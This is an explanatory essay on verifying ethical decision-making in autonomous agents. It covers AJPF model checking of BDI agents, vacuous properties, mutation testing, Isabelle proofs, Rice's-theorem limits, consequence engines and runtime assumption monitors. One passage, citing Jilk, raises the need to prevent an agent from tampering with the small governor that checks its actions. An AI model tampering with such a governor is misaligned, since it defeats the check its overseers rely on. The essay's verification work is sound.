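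The additional safeguards would not catch the fault either. A reversed ranking is still antisymmetric and transitive, so the module would always find a "best" task and would pass the check that it eventually selects one. The informal proof would also go through. In the supplement, Bremner and colleagues' verbal description of the comparison matches the prose, but one step of their proof uses the printed formula.

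The physical robot trials are good evidence that the code was right. In the first trial, a reversed third law would have sent the robot to the dangerous object. In the second, a reversed second law would have sent it away from the object it was ordered to approach. In the third, a reversed first law would have kept it from intercepting the human. None of this happened, so the discrepancy is probably only in the manuscript. The journal's final text would show whether the editors or researchers corrected it, and the archived Python code would show what the robot ran.

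AJPF and the trials could both miss a smaller error. When two tasks would both leave the human too close to danger, a separate clause in the comparison should rank the one that leaves the human farther away higher. In every decision the paper describes, at least one task kept the human safe, so this clause never determined the robot's choice. If this clause alone were reversed, the module would still pass every property and the robot would behave the same way in all five trials. But when every available task was dangerous for the human, the robot would choose the most dangerous one. A few tests of the Python function, with distances on either side of the threshold, would find the error in seconds.

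### Passing for want of a test

Many properties in these studies have the form □(p ⇒ q), which means that q holds whenever p does. If p is never true, the property holds whatever the agent does. Logicians call such a property vacuously true.

A small omission in the interpreter or the environment can let a faulty agent pass the check. If the aircraft's interpreter failed to add the beliefs concern(φ₁) through concern(φ₄), all four published properties would hold for any agent, including one that always chose the worst plan. Similarly, if the delivery robot's environment never reported both routes open, even the faulty version of the robot's program would pass.

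The misprints in the robot's three properties make this a practical question. As printed, the first formula requires that the selected task is never better for the human than the alternative. With the right belief name, `current_task`, a correct module would violate this formula, and AJPF would have reported a counterexample. With the printed name, `current_plan`, the formula is vacuously true. Bremner and colleagues report that the property passed, so either the files that AJPF read were correct and the paper misprints them, or the files match the paper and the pass is no evidence that the module is correct.

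A misprint seems more likely. The fourth property, that the module eventually selects some task, has the right name in the paper, and the researchers' first check of it produced a sensible counterexample. The third printed formula would be vacuous for a correct module even with the right name, because it applies only when the alternative is better for the human than the selected task.

A simple way to detect a vacuous pass is to ask AJPF to verify that the condition never occurs:

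□ ¬**B**(module, current_task(task1))

The verifier wants this check to fail, because the counterexample is a run in which the module selects task 1, which shows that the condition can come true. If AJPF verifies the formula instead, something is wrong with the property, the environment or the program. With only two tasks, the check should add very little work.

A condition can also come true only in runs where nothing is left to test. In the intruder scenario, the landing is the only plan that violates φ₂ or φ₃, and a correct agent tries it last. No untried plans remain by then, so the claim that every untried plan violates something in the list is automatically true. When AJPF checked the correct agent, it therefore never compared the selected plan with an alternative for two of the four published properties. These properties still have some value because they would fail for an agent that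 landed first. Adding a plan that violates only φ₃ would allow a proper test of the property for φ₃. A correct agent would try that plan straight after the left turn, with the landing and the return to base still available for comparison.

### Breaking the program on purpose

Each case above concerns whether the check would reject a broken program. A verifier can use mutation testing to investigate this systematically. They make many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and check every property on each mutant. If a property fails, the check has caught the mutant. If every property holds, either the change doesn't affect the agent's behaviour or the check has a gap. Researchers have drawn up sets of suitable changes for BDI languages, including GOAL and Jason.

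A mutant that swaps the delivery robot's two plans would distinguish the robust repair from the fragile one. The program with the full guard would still pass, while the one that relies on plan order would fail.

A surviving mutant can also show that a scenario has too few plans. In the runway scenario, the agent still turns left if the two mildest ranks are swapped, so even a complete set of properties might not catch the swap. The ranking is still wrong, and the error would matter if one plan damaged only the aircraft and another hit only the runway lights. Adding those two plans to the scenario would let the check detect the error.

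Mutation testing multiplies the time a check takes. At the speed of the original checks, checking a hundred mutants of the aircraft's agent that survive all four properties would take less than three hours. Checking a single surviving mutant of the robot's module would take almost nine days with three tasks, but less than two and a half minutes with two.

However, checking with only two tasks misses some faults. The module should select a task only if it beats every other task, but suppose a mutant selects any task that beats at least one other. With two tasks these rules are identical, so the mutant passes the check. With three, it can select the second-best task and leave the human closer to danger than necessary. The verifier would have to run this mutant with three tasks to catch it, but that need not take days, because AJPF stops as soon as it finds a counterexample.

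## What can proof and testing add to model checking?

AJPF runs an agent's program on unverified software, and its search takes too long when there are more than a few plans or tasks to compare. A mathematical proof can cover any number of plans, and tests can reach the code that AJPF leaves out. However, most proofs so far concern a description of a program rather than the program itself, and tests cover only the runs that somebody tries.

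### What AJPF takes on trust

AJPF explores an agent's program by running an interpreter. The interpreter's developers work from the operational semantics of the agent's programming language, a set of rules that define how each step of reasoning changes the agent's state. Dennis and colleagues did not verify that their interpreters follow these rules, because that would have been a large separate project. Their interpreter for GOAL runs a variant of the published language, since it represents the agent's basic actions as plans. They thought it feasible to prove the two versions equivalent but did not do so.

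How much this matters depends on which interpreter runs the finished agent. If it is the one that AJPF ran, the search covered most of its mistakes. For example, an interpreter that ignored guards would make the agent choose badly during the check, and a suitable property would fail. A different interpreter may behave differently even if neither has a bug. Gwendolen takes the first applicable plan in the list, whereas the semantics of BDI languages usually allow any applicable plan. If the delivery robot's programmer repairs it by listing the wall plan first, the robot will pass the check under Gwendolen's rule but will sometimes block the fire exit under an interpreter that picks an applicable plan at random.

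Model checking can miss a bug in code that the agent and the model checker share. In the AIL, the same procedure evaluates both guards and the operator **B** in properties. If it returned false when the robot did believe the wall route was open, the robot would block the exit. AJPF would use the same procedure, get the same wrong answer, and find no violation.

Java PathFinder also has a small chance of missing states in any one search, because it recognises a state by its hash, a number it computes from the state's contents. Two different states can in principle have the same hash, and the tool might then skip one of them and everything that follows from it.

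When an agent is translated for model checking, the result also depends on the translation being correct. A bug in the parser for the robot with Asimov's laws could make AJPF check a different agent from the one running on the robot.

Finally, each search covers a fixed number of options. AJPF checked that robot's decision module with at most three tasks, although the module sometimes compares five.

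### A proof for any number of plans

Here is a simple function for choosing the best plan from a list:

```
best(list):
  if the list has one plan, return it
  otherwise:
    p = the first plan
    q = best(the rest of the list)
    return p if p ranks at least as high as q
    otherwise return q
```

The proof shows that, for any non-empty list of plans, the function returns a plan from the list that ranks at least as high as all the others. It uses induction on the length of the list, showing that the result holds for one plan and that if it holds for *n* plans, it also holds for *n* + 1.

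1. With one plan, the function returns that plan, which ranks at least as high as itself.
2. With *n* + 1 plans, the rest of the list has *n* plans, so by assumption *q* ranks at least as high as all of them. If *p* ranks at least as high as *q*, the function returns *p*, which therefore ranks at least as high as everything in the list. If not, *q* ranks higher than *p*, and the function returns *q*, which ranks at least as high as everything in the list.

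This argument has only two cases, however many plans there are.

The second step works only if the ranking is total and transitive. The earlier comparison with a 30-centimetre margin is not transitive, because A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Given the list A, B, C, the function selects B over C and then A over B. It returns A, although C beats A.

The dictionary-order scores described earlier for the aircraft's plans give a total and transitive ranking, so the proof applies with any number of concerns. The proof does not rule out a reversed ordering in the policy, an available plan missing from the list, a wrong label from the planner, or an agent that fails to execute the plan it selected.

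### From a theorem to running code

People make mistakes in proofs, so researchers often use an interactive theorem prover (or proof assistant), such as Isabelle/HOL. The user writes the definitions and main steps, and the program fills in the small steps down to the axioms. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) explains that a small kernel checks every inference, so a bug in Isabelle's other tools cannot make it accept a flawed proof.

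Jensen argues in *Towards Verifying GOAL Agents in Isabelle/HOL* that verification tools should also be backed by proof, because tests are not enough to show they are reliable. By that standard, AJPF's interpreters still need a proof.

A proof about `best` applies to a mathematical definition, not the code the aircraft runs. One could try to verify the existing code, but *Unifying Model Execution and Deductive Verification with Interaction Trees in Isabelle/HOL* (2024) notes that this first requires formalising the programming language's semantics in Isabelle and providing a system of rules for reasoning about programs. This would be a problem for Python, which has no official formal semantics.

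The alternative is to write the function in Isabelle and have Isabelle generate the code. *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (2025) describes this approach, which can produce OCaml, Haskell or Scala through a thin layer of rewriting. Scala programs can run on the Java virtual machine, so an interpreter built with the AIL could in principle call a generated selection function. The developers would still have to trust the rewriting layer, the Scala compiler and the code that passes plans to the function. But the selection function is a good candidate for this approach because it is short and the rest of the ethical reasoning depends on it.

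### Proofs about agent languages

Proofs about whole agents are harder because they must handle beliefs, goals and actions that change over time. In *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues introduced the GOAL language and rules for proving properties of its programs, which they used to prove one example program correct. Jensen's 2022 paper *Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents* formalised this approach in Isabelle/HOL.

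Jensen represents an agent's state as a list of beliefs and a list of goals. The beliefs must be consistent, and no goal may be impossible or already achieved according to the agent's beliefs. The effect of an action takes the form of a Hoare triple, which gives a condition before the action and a condition after it. One triple in his example says:

```
{ the agent believes it is in the room and holding a block }
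  go to the dropzone
{ the agent believes it is in the dropzone }
```

Other triples state what an action leaves unchanged. For example, the rest of the proof requires the agent to remember that it is holding the block when it goes to the dropzone. Jensen proves that his rules for deriving new triples are sound, meaning they never derive a false statement from true ones. He then proves that certain statements about whole runs follow from triples about single actions.

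Jensen's example agent has to go to a room, walk up to a block, pick it up, return to the dropzone and put it down. Jensen proves each step separately, then combines the proofs to show that the agent eventually believes it has collected the block. The result assumes that the agent will always try each action again eventually, since an agent that never tried to pick anything up would never finish.

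The general framework takes about 2,400 lines and the example another 1,100. That is a lot for an agent with five actions, only one of which makes sense at any moment. An ethical agent is interesting when it has to choose between several possible actions, and Jensen notes that a proof then has to consider all the paths to the goal. He also found the proofs tedious because Isabelle's automatic tools do not suit them well without further work.

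The theorems cover the GOAL language and a simplified description of one agent, but not running code. Jensen's *Towards Verifying a Blocks World for Teams GOAL Agent* describes how to translate GOAL code into the logic, but he has not formalised that step in Isabelle, so a mistake in it could mean that the theorem does not hold for the program. The framework also handles only one agent at a time and only statements without variables. Jensen suggests extending the method to a general toolkit such as the AIL but calls the idea speculative. Unlike Gwendolen agents, GOAL agents choose individual actions instead of plans from a library.

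Costantini and her colleagues formalised DALI, a logic-based agent language, and its interpreter, and proved that the interpreter follows the language's semantics (Costantini, 2020, *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*). AJPF's interpreters lack this kind of proof. The DALI proof appears to concern a formal description of the interpreter, so somebody would still have to show that the code matches it.

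Other researchers have encoded the BDI language CAN in bigraphs. A bigraph combines two graphs of the same objects, one showing which objects contain which and the other showing which are linked. Rules for changing a bigraph can represent the steps of an agent's reasoning, and software can explore the resulting states. This method model-checks a translated program and does not prove results for an arbitrary number of plans. But CAN, unlike Gwendolen, lets the agent choose any applicable plan, so the results do not depend on the order of the plans in the file.

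Mermet and Simon (2016) applied proof to ethics by checking a formal specification of an agent against properties derived from an ethical rule. The proof applies to the finished program only if the programmers implement that specification correctly.

### Checking a design

Engineers can also check a robot's design against rules before they write its program. One notation for such rules is SLEEC, which stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. A SLEEC rule has a trigger, a required response and any exceptions. For example, one rule might be that when the fire alarm sounds, the delivery robot must clear the exit within 30 seconds, unless a person is in its way.

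A refinement checker compares such rules with a formal model of the design. The design refines a rule if the rule allows every sequence of events that the design can produce. If the robot can hear the alarm, wait 40 seconds with nobody in its way and only then move, that sequence is a counterexample. Without the time limit, a robot that never moved would not break the rule, because it could still respond later. The exceptions set priorities case by case, whereas an ethical policy ranks all its concerns in one list.

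An engineer can write the design in RoboChart, a notation for describing robots as state machines. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) gives RoboChart models a simplified semantics in Isabelle. Because these models can contain sets and real numbers, an engineer can reason about exact distances without dividing the floor into a grid. The method also automates proofs that a model never deadlocks, or reaches a state from which it cannot continue. A programmer could still make mistakes when turning the model into code.

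Ghosh and Smith, in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* (2025), checked a model of an unmanned aircraft taking off, adapted from the aircraft study by Dennis and colleagues. Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Their method starts with a model in which every state leads to every other state. It then removes the transitions that involve forbidden actions, such as turning right into an obstacle, and makes the aircraft stay where it is instead. They ran six queries in the model checker NuSMV, with 3 to 40 obstacles, and each query took 41 to 116 milliseconds.

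The speed is less impressive than it looks, because each obstacle adds one step to the model instead of multiplying the number of situations. The questions are also a weak test of ethics. One is whether the aircraft takes off on some path, which could be true even if most paths ended badly. None concerns whether the aircraft can perform a forbidden action, and the method has already removed those actions. The check shows that the aircraft can still take off in a model without the forbidden actions. It does not involve an aircraft's program, and the rules do not rank one harm against another.

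*Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* (2023) deals with harder choices. In one example, a drone above a football stadium is about to run out of battery. It can either crash into the stadium or climb above 500 feet and hit a small passenger aircraft. Here too, the researchers checked a design, using the model checker MCMAS to check teams of people and drones for safety, human control and ethical behaviour, with up to 11 agents in two teams. When a property fails, the engineer can use the counterexample to explain why the drone may not take an action.

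### A care robot's rules

In *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, Dyoub and Lisi (2025) check ethical decision models for faults in the rules themselves. Their example is a care robot whose patient refuses to take some medicine. The robot can accept the refusal, try again later or try again now. It decides based on the risk to the patient, which it estimates from the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition.

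The rules use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. For example, an illness might be "highly severe" to degree 0.9. Each rule also has a certainty factor, a number that expresses confidence in the rule. Dyoub and Lisi split the robot's six rules into 12 simpler ones and turned them into a Petri net, a diagram of places and transitions. Each of the 12 places stands for a statement, such as "the risk is low", and a marker on the place shows that the statement currently holds. Each of the 12 transitions stands for a rule and can put a marker on a new place. If the illness is mild and the patient's mental condition is good, one transition puts a marker on "the risk is low", and the next puts one on the decision to accept the refusal.

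Exploring the net can reveal missing, contradictory, circular and redundant rules, but Dyoub and Lisi found none. They then compared the rules with a reference model of the kind medical experts would supply. The robot's rules left out the long-term consequences of missing the medicine and a rule that used those consequences, so Dyoub and Lisi added both.

They also tested two expected results numerically. In the first, the illness is highly severe to degree 0.9 and the mental condition is bad to degree 0.8. Multiplying the smaller number, 0.8, by the rule's certainty factor, 0.9, gives a degree of 0.72 for high risk. This passes because the reference requires more than 0.70.

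The second result fails. The illness is moderately severe to degree 0.9, the mental condition is good to degree 0.8, and the long-term consequences are medium to degree 0.8. The reference requires more than 0.70 for "try again later", but the calculation gives 0.64. Dyoub and Lisi conclude that the robot's rules need correcting.

The mistake may instead be in the reference. The calculation leaves out the last rule's certainty factor of 0.80, which the paper's formula includes. Including it lowers the result to about 0.51. Even if all three inputs were true to degree 1, the result would be 1 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, so no patient could satisfy the requirement. Both certainty factors also come from the reference model, so the experts' confidence in their rules conflicts with the result they expect.

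This kind of check can expose a contradiction in the rules before anyone builds the robot, but it does not show that a program follows them. When Dyoub and Lisi wrote the paper, they had written the risk estimation part in Python and were still working on the rest.

### Testing the running program

A test runs the real program, including its arithmetic and libraries, without translating it. Costantini repeats Wallace's observation that testing is inherently incomplete, since testers can hardly identify every critical scenario. Jensen, citing Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), writes that agent systems are often more complex than ordinary procedural programs.

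A BDI agent tries another plan when one fails. Suppose an agent has two plans for a goal and may try them in either order, each at most once. If each plan is a single action that can succeed or fail, there are six possible runs. The agent can start with either plan, and it can then succeed with that plan, succeed with the other after the first fails, or fail with both.

Now suppose each plan for the main goal has two smaller goals, which the agent pursues one after the other, and each smaller goal has two single-action plans. Adding another level in the same way gives the last row of the table.

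| Levels of goals | Plans in the program | Runs if no action fails | Runs if any action can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 552 |
| 3 | 42 | 128 | about 27 billion |

A program with 42 plans is not large, but nobody could test all its runs.

Testers therefore use a weaker requirement, such as using every plan at least once, which takes only eight runs for the program with 42 plans. This can miss the faults that matter for ethics. For example, tests that open one of the delivery robot's routes at a time use both of its plans but miss its fault. Similarly, the faulty aircraft agent that lands instead of returning to base makes its mistake only after the left turn has failed. The tests need to cover combinations of available plans and failures, not just individual plans.

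Random tests do this with little effort for a selection function. The tester generates lists of plans with random violations and compares the agent's choice with an independent reference function's. Twenty random lists of two plans have about a 94% chance of exposing the faulty function that compares plans only by their worst violation, and fifty have about a 99.9% chance. The lists can also contain a dozen plans, far more than AJPF could handle.

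Rare faults take more tests to find. If a fault affects one list in a million, testers need about three million random lists for a 95% chance of finding it. Running that many tests is feasible for a short function that runs in microseconds, but not for a robot that takes a minute to cross a room. Testers can use mutation testing to estimate how many small faults their tests would catch.

Somebody still has to find the cause when a test fails. Jensen describes a framework by Koeman and colleagues that automatically detects failures in agent programs using conditions the tester writes. Its developers say locating the fault behind a failure needs more work.

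### Why no tool can check every agent

Faster computers would let AJPF check more tasks, but no tool could check every possible agent. A delivery robot might run some calculation and, if the calculation ever finishes, block the fire exit even though the wall route is open. To decide whether this robot follows its policy, a tool would have to decide whether the calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs. Rice's theorem extends the result to any property of what a program computes, except properties that all programs have or that none has.

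*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) applies Rice's theorem to agents. Jilk treats an agent as a program that picks its next action based on the history of its inputs and actions, and a set of rules as a list of acceptable histories. He assumes that the rules forbid something and always leave the agent at least one acceptable action. He concludes that no general procedure can decide whether an agent always follows such rules.

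A rule against doing any harm would not meet Jilk's second condition, because in some emergencies every action does harm. His proof excludes standards that compare bad actions. But any finite list of ranked plans has a best one, so the rule "choose a plan that the policy ranks best" does meet the condition, and ranking harms does not avoid the problem.

Restricting an agent to yes-or-no beliefs and a limited set of inputs can leave few enough states for AJPF to search them all and give a definite answer, although the search may still take too long.

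Some languages have such restrictions built in. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) introduces LISA, short for Limited Instruction Set Agent, a simpler version of the AgentSpeak design. Its developers proved that they can represent any LISA agent as a Markov model, a set of states with probabilities for moving between them. Software generates the input for the model checker PRISM from the agent's program, which includes a description of its environment. The programmer has fewer ways to write an agent, but nobody has to build the model by hand.

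Jilk's result also allows proofs about particular agents. For example, an agent that never acts takes no forbidden action. For a more useful agent, the developers might have to redo the proof after every change to its code, and learning would make the proof even harder. Jilk therefore suggests proving the correctness of a small governor that checks each proposed action. The developers could then change the rest of the agent without repeating the proof, unless they changed its sensors or the actions it can take. They would also have to prevent the agent from tampering with the governor.

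## Can a correctly working agent still let harm happen?

Dennis and colleagues claim that their aircraft agent executes the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". The check does not test whether those beliefs are true. They come from sensors, planners, and simulators that predict the results of an action. If any of these sources is wrong, the agent can choose correctly and still hurt someone.

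In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster divide verification into two analyses. One establishes that the system makes only correct choices given what it believes, and the other how accurate its beliefs are. For example, nobody can guarantee that a satellite will never drift off its path, but engineers can try to show that it will notice when it has drifted and then intend to return. AJPF can check on the agent's code that it will form this intention, but noticing the drift depends on sensors, so engineers need other methods to check that.

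### A robot that simulates its actions

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, a robot's consequence engine passes its check, but a simulated person in the robot's care usually falls into a hole. The engine simulates each action available to the robot and uses the predicted outcomes to choose among them.

Winfield and colleagues had already built such an engine in Python for e-pucks, small, simple robots. One e-puck headed for a target while one or two others, standing in for humans, headed for a hole. The first robot could save a "human" by driving towards it, because the stand-ins automatically turned away to avoid collisions. The engine scored each action with a weighted sum of how close it took the robot to its target and to the humans, and whether it put anyone in danger.

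Dennis, Fisher and Winfield wrote a new engine that AJPF could check. It has two rules:

1. **Model applicable actions.** The engine simulates each action the robot could take now and records the outcome for each type of actor, such as "human, hole".
2. **Evaluate outcomes.** The engine goes through the types of actor in order of priority. For the first, it adds up the severity of each action's outcomes and keeps only the actions with the lowest total. It then filters the remaining actions in the same way for the next type.

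Suppose a collision has severity 4, a fall into the hole has severity 10, and humans come before robots. If the robot stays away, the human falls in (10 for the human, 0 for the robot). If it drives into the human's path, they collide (4 each). A third route also causes a collision but then takes the robot into the hole (4 for the human, 14 for the robot). The first filter removes staying away, and the second removes the third route, so the robot drives into the human's path. If several actions remain after both filters, a separate function picks the one that ends closest to the robot's goal.

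### The engine alone and the engine in a grid

To check the engine alone, the researchers used the 65,536 combinations of actions and outcomes mentioned earlier. The four actions were placeholders with no content. The four outcomes were the human falling into the hole, the robot falling into the hole, the human having a collision, and the robot having a collision. The engine originally had no beliefs that could be used to state a property, so the researchers made it store its predictions and selected actions as beliefs.

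AJPF verified that if the engine selects an action predicted to end with the human in the hole, every other action is predicted to end that way too. If it selects an action that puts the robot in the hole, every alternative puts the human or the robot in the hole or involves the human in a collision. The researchers proved similar properties for the other outcomes and concluded that the engine follows the priorities they intended.

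They also ran the engine in the five-by-five grid described earlier, where each of two humans has a 50% chance of moving towards a hole at every step. The hole is in the centre, and the robot and the humans start in a column along one side. The robot can move in a straight line to any square in one step. The engine predicts that any human next to the hole will fall in.

AJPF verified that the robot always reaches its goal, but it could not verify that the humans stay out of the hole. PRISM calculated that human 1 never falls in and that human 2 falls in with probability 0.71875.

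At the start, nobody is next to the hole, so the engine predicts that any move that avoids the humans will not harm them. The robot therefore goes to the far corner, the closest it can safely get to its goal in one move. From there, the hole can lie between the robot and human 2. If human 2 is then about to fall in, the robot would fall in before reaching them. Every available action ends with human 2 in the hole, so any action the engine selects satisfies the property from the isolated check.

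The robot's mistake was its previous move, to a corner where it could not help. The engine did not predict this because it simulates only one action at a time. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield acknowledge that the engine cannot detect that an action may lead to a situation where only unethical actions remain. Both results are therefore true, because the engine ranks its predictions correctly but they do not extend far enough ahead to protect human 2.

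A narrower property did hold for both humans, namely that a human does not fall in if the robot perceives that they are in danger and that it has a safe path to them. (The placement of the brackets makes the printed formula much weaker, but the explanation beside it suggests this reading.) The researchers had expected trouble when both humans moved towards the hole at once, because the robot would have to choose between them. In the grid, however, the hole always blocked the robot's way to human 2 in those cases, so the robot never had to choose between two people it could reach.

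The results were quite different from those of the e-pucks:

| With two humans | Grid, calculated | E-pucks, observed |
|---|---|---|
| Robot saves at least one | 100% | about 58% |
| Robot saves both | 28% | 9% |

The grid column counts every human who stays out of the hole as saved, including any who never came near it. This slightly inflates the grid robot's score, but the main difference is speed. The grid robot can reach any square in one step, while an e-puck has to drive to each human and often did not have time to reach both. With only one human to save, the e-puck succeeded every time. The e-pucks playing humans also moved steadily towards the hole instead of choosing at random at each step, so small differences in their starting time and direction affected the result. The two settings also used different decision code, since the Python engine uses weighted scores and the new engine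 uses filters.

### A harmful plan with a harmless label

An agent that relies on a planner can make a similar mistake without simulating anything. In the brake-failure scenario, an airport worker is standing to the right of the runway. Suppose the planner's data does not include the worker:

| Plan | Ranks according to the planner | Correct ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left, through the lights | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
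| Turn right, towards the worker | 1 | 1, 3 |
| Continue into the manned aircraft | 4 | 4 |

The planner labels turning right as damaging only the aircraft itself, so the agent turns right and hits the worker. No property fails, because the other two plans have worse labels. A larger search would not help. When Dennis and colleagues checked the agent with anonymous plans, AJPF tried every combination of labels, including this one, and turning right is the correct choice for these labels.

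The agent cannot tell whether the planner checked for people and found nobody, or never checked. A programmer can reduce this risk by requiring positive evidence that an action is safe. *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) describes a cruise control agent that accelerates towards the speed limit only if it believes that doing so is safe. If the sensors never report that it is safe, the car does not accelerate. However, under the same rule, if the brake pedal's sensor never reports anything, the agent reasons as if the driver's foot were off the brake.

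### Good reasons and bad outcomes

Fisher, Dennis and Webster argue that it is reasonable to judge an agent by its choices rather than their effects, both because the real world is too hard to model and because we judge people the same way. We consider that someone has behaved safely if they took account of the information they had and competently made the safest decision they could. Regulators can check an agent's choices, whereas they usually take a pilot's good intentions on trust.

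The researchers also distinguish a robot that causes danger by accident from one that does so knowingly. They think the difference matters to the public, and that few safeguards would protect people from a "vindictive" robot. If an agent passed the check and something still goes wrong, investigators can start by examining its beliefs.

But the airport worker is injured whatever the agent believed. Regulators also care about outcomes. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) mentions that aviation typically requires catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. A crash counts towards that figure whether it was caused by a wrong label or a wrong choice. The comparison with a pilot doesn't entirely excuse the agent either, because we expect a competent pilot to question an implausible instrument reading, and an agent will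 do so only if somebody has programmed it to.

The defence explains blame better than it justifies putting an agent into service. That decision also requires evidence that the agent's beliefs are accurate, which Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept by treating accuracy as a separate analysis. They also want future checks to include probabilities, so that an agent never chooses an option it believes is more likely to end badly than the others. This would help when the agent's beliefs take unreliable sensors into account, but not when the agent is confident in a false belief.

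### Monitoring the assumptions

Some of this evidence can come from watching the agent in use. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes the general idea. Before deployment, engineers verify a component under assumptions about its environment. They cannot confirm these assumptions until they know what the environment will be, so they add a monitor that tests them while the component runs.

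A team that included AJPF's developers began applying this to BDI agents in *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018). Assuming that some combinations of inputs never occur shortens AJPF's search, but the result then holds only while the assumption does. The researchers write their assumptions as a trace expression, which defines the permitted sequences of events, and software generates both the verification environment and the monitor from it. Trace expressions are hard to read, so *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) added a simpler language, with lines such as "when car believes driver_accelerates it believes safe".

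The cruise control agent has four yes-or-no inputs: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking, and whether the driver is accelerating. In 2018, Ferrando and colleagues assumed that the driver never uses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe. These assumptions rule out 6 of the 16 input combinations. They checked that, once the car has believed it is safe, it will always eventually either believe that again or be braking. The 2021 study used slightly different assumptions and added an agent for a simulation of the Mars rover Curiosity.

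| Agent | Without assumptions | With assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 2018 | 4,906 states, 30 min 37 s | 1,677 states, 8 min 22 s |
| Cruise control, 2021 | 7,378 states, 12 min 7 s | 2,947 states, 4 min 33 s |
| Mars rover, 2021 | ran out of memory | 10,438 states, 51 s |

The monitor receives a message whenever the system adds or removes one of these beliefs or the agent takes an action. If the trace expression does not permit the event at that point, the monitor reports a violation.

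To test the monitor, the researchers changed the cruise control so that it could no longer overrule the driver. AJPF still verified the property under the assumptions, but without them it was now false, because a driver who kept accelerating in unsafe conditions could prevent the car from ever braking. In the simulator, the researchers could then crash the car by accelerating when it was unsafe. The monitor logged the violation as an error as soon as they accelerated, but did not prevent the crash. A violation means that the car has left the conditions AJPF checked. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the system could then hand control to a person or a failsafe. During testing, the developers could instead correct the assumption and repeat the verification.

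For the rover, they assumed that the command to open its camera mast always results in the belief that the mast is open. They then made the mast fail. After the command, the monitor would accept only that belief as the next event, so it reported the failure when the rover tried to turn its wheels instead. The assumption had no deadline, so if the rover had waited, the monitor would not have reported the failure.

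The monitor took an average of about 0.5 milliseconds per event for the car and 0.68 for the rover. The time per event did not increase during a run, and memory use hardly changed. By these measures, a monitor is efficient enough for a robot with limited computing power.

### What a monitor can miss

The monitor reads the agent's beliefs and cannot check them against the world, so if a faulty sensor had reported that the mast was open, the monitor would have accepted it. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a sensor that should send 20 updates a second. An agent can easily detect a drop to 10, but wrong values that arrive on time are often harder to detect. The agent may still catch them if it has a description of what the data should look like.

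A monitor also cannot detect that something will never happen. For example, we assumed earlier that the rubble will eventually be cleared if the robot keeps lifting it. A monitor can never report that this assumption is false, because however long the robot has been lifting, the next load might be the last. Ferrando and colleagues describe a version of temporal logic for monitors that gives the result "inconclusive" in such cases. The engineer could instead assume that the rubble will be clear within ten minutes, which a monitor with a clock can test.

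Conversely, an alarm does not always mean danger. A driver who briefly presses both pedals violates the 2018 assumption, but the car might still be safe. The researchers left separating dangerous violations from acceptable ones to later work. The distinction matters in practice because people tend to ignore an alarm that keeps going off when there is no danger.

The monitor must also test the same assumptions that AJPF used, and the researchers have not proved that the generated environment matches the trace expression. The 2018 definition of the environment, as printed, requires the driver to always be pressing exactly one pedal, while the monitor also accepts a driver who is pressing neither. If the software followed the printed definition, the monitor would raise no alarm when the driver pressed neither pedal, even though AJPF had never explored that situation. The 2021 definition does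 not have this problem, so the 2018 version may contain a misprint. Sokolsky and colleagues address a related risk. Input often reaches a component through a software library that changes its format, so they verify before deployment that the monitor's alarms would correspond to real violations.

The monitor itself may also contain errors. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) notes that most monitoring tools in use are unverified. It presents a detector that its developers verified against its specification. The detector finds *concurrency anomalies*, which are faults that arise when programs run at the same time. Somebody also has to decide what to monitor, which Costantini, citing earlier work, describes as the biggest bottleneck.

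The same method could help an ethical agent. The three-task check of the robot with Asimov's laws relied on the assumption that the robot's comparisons never form a cycle, and a monitor could test this each time the robot makes a decision. The monitor could detect a wrong plan label only if the agent had another source of information to compare the label with.

### Beliefs and plans from language models

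Language models are a new source of beliefs and plans for BDI agents. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes how they could extract beliefs from large amounts of text, break a task into smaller goals and adapt plans as circumstances change. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* cites work on generating plans for abstract goals while a BDI agent is running. How much AJPF could still check depends on what the language model supplies.

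If a language model supplies only beliefs from a fixed list, verification changes very little. For example, a language model might read airport notices and tell the aircraft's agent whether a runway is closed. AJPF can treat this as one more yes-or-no input and try both answers, so the result about the agent's choices holds even if the model misreads every notice. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* divides the work in a similar way, with a BDI agent making the executive decisions and machine learning confined to narrower jobs, such as classifying images. But if the language model can add beliefs outside the list, the verification environment no longer covers every input.

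A language model that writes plans would take the place of Ethan's planner. The check with anonymous plans does not depend on where the plans come from, so it would still apply to the selection mechanism. But if the model also labels its own plans, one danger missing from the labels is enough for the agent to select a harmful plan. A separate simulator or set of rules could supply the labels, but it could be wrong too. AJPF would also not have checked the steps of a new plan, and running it again could take too long for an aircraft in an emergency. In 2013, Fisher, Dennis and Webster were interested in how an agent might reason about a new plan to make sure it would not violate any important properties, but they left this to future work.

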